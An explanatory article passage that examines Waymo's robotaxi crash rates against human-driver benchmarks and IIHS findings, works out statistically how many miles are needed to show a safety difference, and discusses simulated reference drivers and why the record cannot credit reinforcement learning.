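Over the whole distance, the benchmark predicts about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and Waymo had three. It had 841 fewer crashes with injuries of any kind than predicted. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, notes that the company had not previously expressed its record as a number of crashes avoided. The headline gives the figure as 841 injuries, but it counts crashes, and one crash can injure several people.

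Waymo's crash counts come from reports that US regulators require, and include crashes that were somebody else's fault. The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. They leave out freeways. They also give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because people crash more often in dense parts of a city.

The benchmark for injury crashes also includes an upward correction for the roughly 32 percent that people don't report to the police. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would still be 74 percent, instead of 82. Newer cars don't explain the difference either. Waymo cites an insurance study of 25 million miles in which Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of recent models.

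An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation, found a smaller advantage for a broader class of crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The institute's researchers read the reports and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have told the police about. A fair comparison with people therefore required human judgement, even though it is easy to verify whether two cars touched.

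The IIHS comparison probably understates Waymo's advantage, because people don't report about half of all crashes and the study didn't correct for this. In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different kinds of crashes and different periods, and Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the districts it serves. Across all the cities, IIHS found 81 percent fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's overall figure.

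The advantage varies widely by type of crash. In collisions between vehicles at junctions, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, against 404 predicted from the benchmark. In front-to-rear collisions, which made up nearly half of its injury crashes, it had 88 against 169. *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the IIHS report, found that automated cars were unlikely to be the striking vehicle, so many of these crashes were probably other drivers running into a Waymo car. nuPlan's fault rule would not count most such crashes against the car, but the counts can't show whether it had braked in a way the driver behind would not expect.

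### How many miles are enough

For rare events, the number of crashes in a given distance roughly follows a Poisson distribution. If human drivers have $\lambda$ crashes per million miles, the probability that a car with the same rate completes $m$ million miles without one is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda m}$$

To show with 95 percent confidence that a car's rate is lower, this probability has to be at most 0.05. The car then needs

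$$m \ge \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

million miles without a crash. With the benchmark of 0.21 for serious injury or death, that is about 14 million miles.

A car that does crash sometimes needs much more. Suppose its true rate is 20 percent below the benchmark. Over a distance in which people would have $n$ crashes, it expects $0.8n$. Chance alone would move the human count by about $\sqrt{n}$, so the difference has to be about $1.645\sqrt{n}$ to reach the same confidence:

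$$0.2n = 1.645\sqrt{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \approx 68$$

Even at that distance, the car has only about a 50% chance of passing the test. The last row of the table assumes one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is the right order of magnitude for US roads.

| Outcome | Human crashes per million miles | Million miles needed with no crash | Million miles needed if 20% safer |
|---|---|---|---|
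| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 | 18 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.61 | 1.9 | 42 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 | 320 |
| Death | 0.01 | 300 | 6,800 |

Waymo has driven more than enough miles to establish its 95 percent reduction in serious crashes, but they would not have been enough to establish a 20 percent reduction. The company says it doesn't yet have enough miles to test deaths separately. A driver at the human benchmark would have a 99.95 percent chance of covering World Engine's 200 kilometres (about 124 miles) without an injury crash.

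Outsiders cannot calculate crashes per mile for most other companies. IIHS notes that US rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage.

### A stricter human standard

The human benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Waymo therefore also compares its system with a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict", or NIEON. It can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo instead estimates how well an attentive person would have avoided a particular collision.

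*Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* (Dent, June 2026) reports on a newer model called ReD, which Waymo likens to a behavioural crash dummy. A virtual driver has an important advantage over the recorded drivers on nuPlan because it can respond when the traffic around it changes. However, the comparison then depends on how accurately the model represents human reactions, and a reference driver that reacts too slowly would make any policy look good.

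Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its own system in each driver's place. The system avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had to respond. This provides evidence about fatal crashes without requiring billions of miles of driving, but the evidence again comes from simulation.

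### Why the record can't credit reinforcement learning

Waymo's crash rate reflects its whole service, including several kinds of sensors, detailed maps, learned models, a validation layer and human agents the cars can ask for help in unusual situations. Waymo's published research includes a paper on large-scale imitation and another on a policy trained with both imitation and reward, but neither establishes what software the robotaxis run. The low crash rate is therefore no better evidence for imitation than for reinforcement learning.

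The mileage also spans many versions of the software. If Waymo began to rely more on reinforcement learning this year, most of the miles would come from earlier versions. Separating the data by version would leave fewer crashes for measuring the safety of each.

A direct test would need two fleets with the same cars, maps and safety checks, only one of them trained with reinforcement learning. If the training lowered injury crashes by a fifth, from 0.67 to 0.54 per million miles, each fleet would have to drive about 180 million miles to have an even chance of showing the difference with 95 percent confidence.
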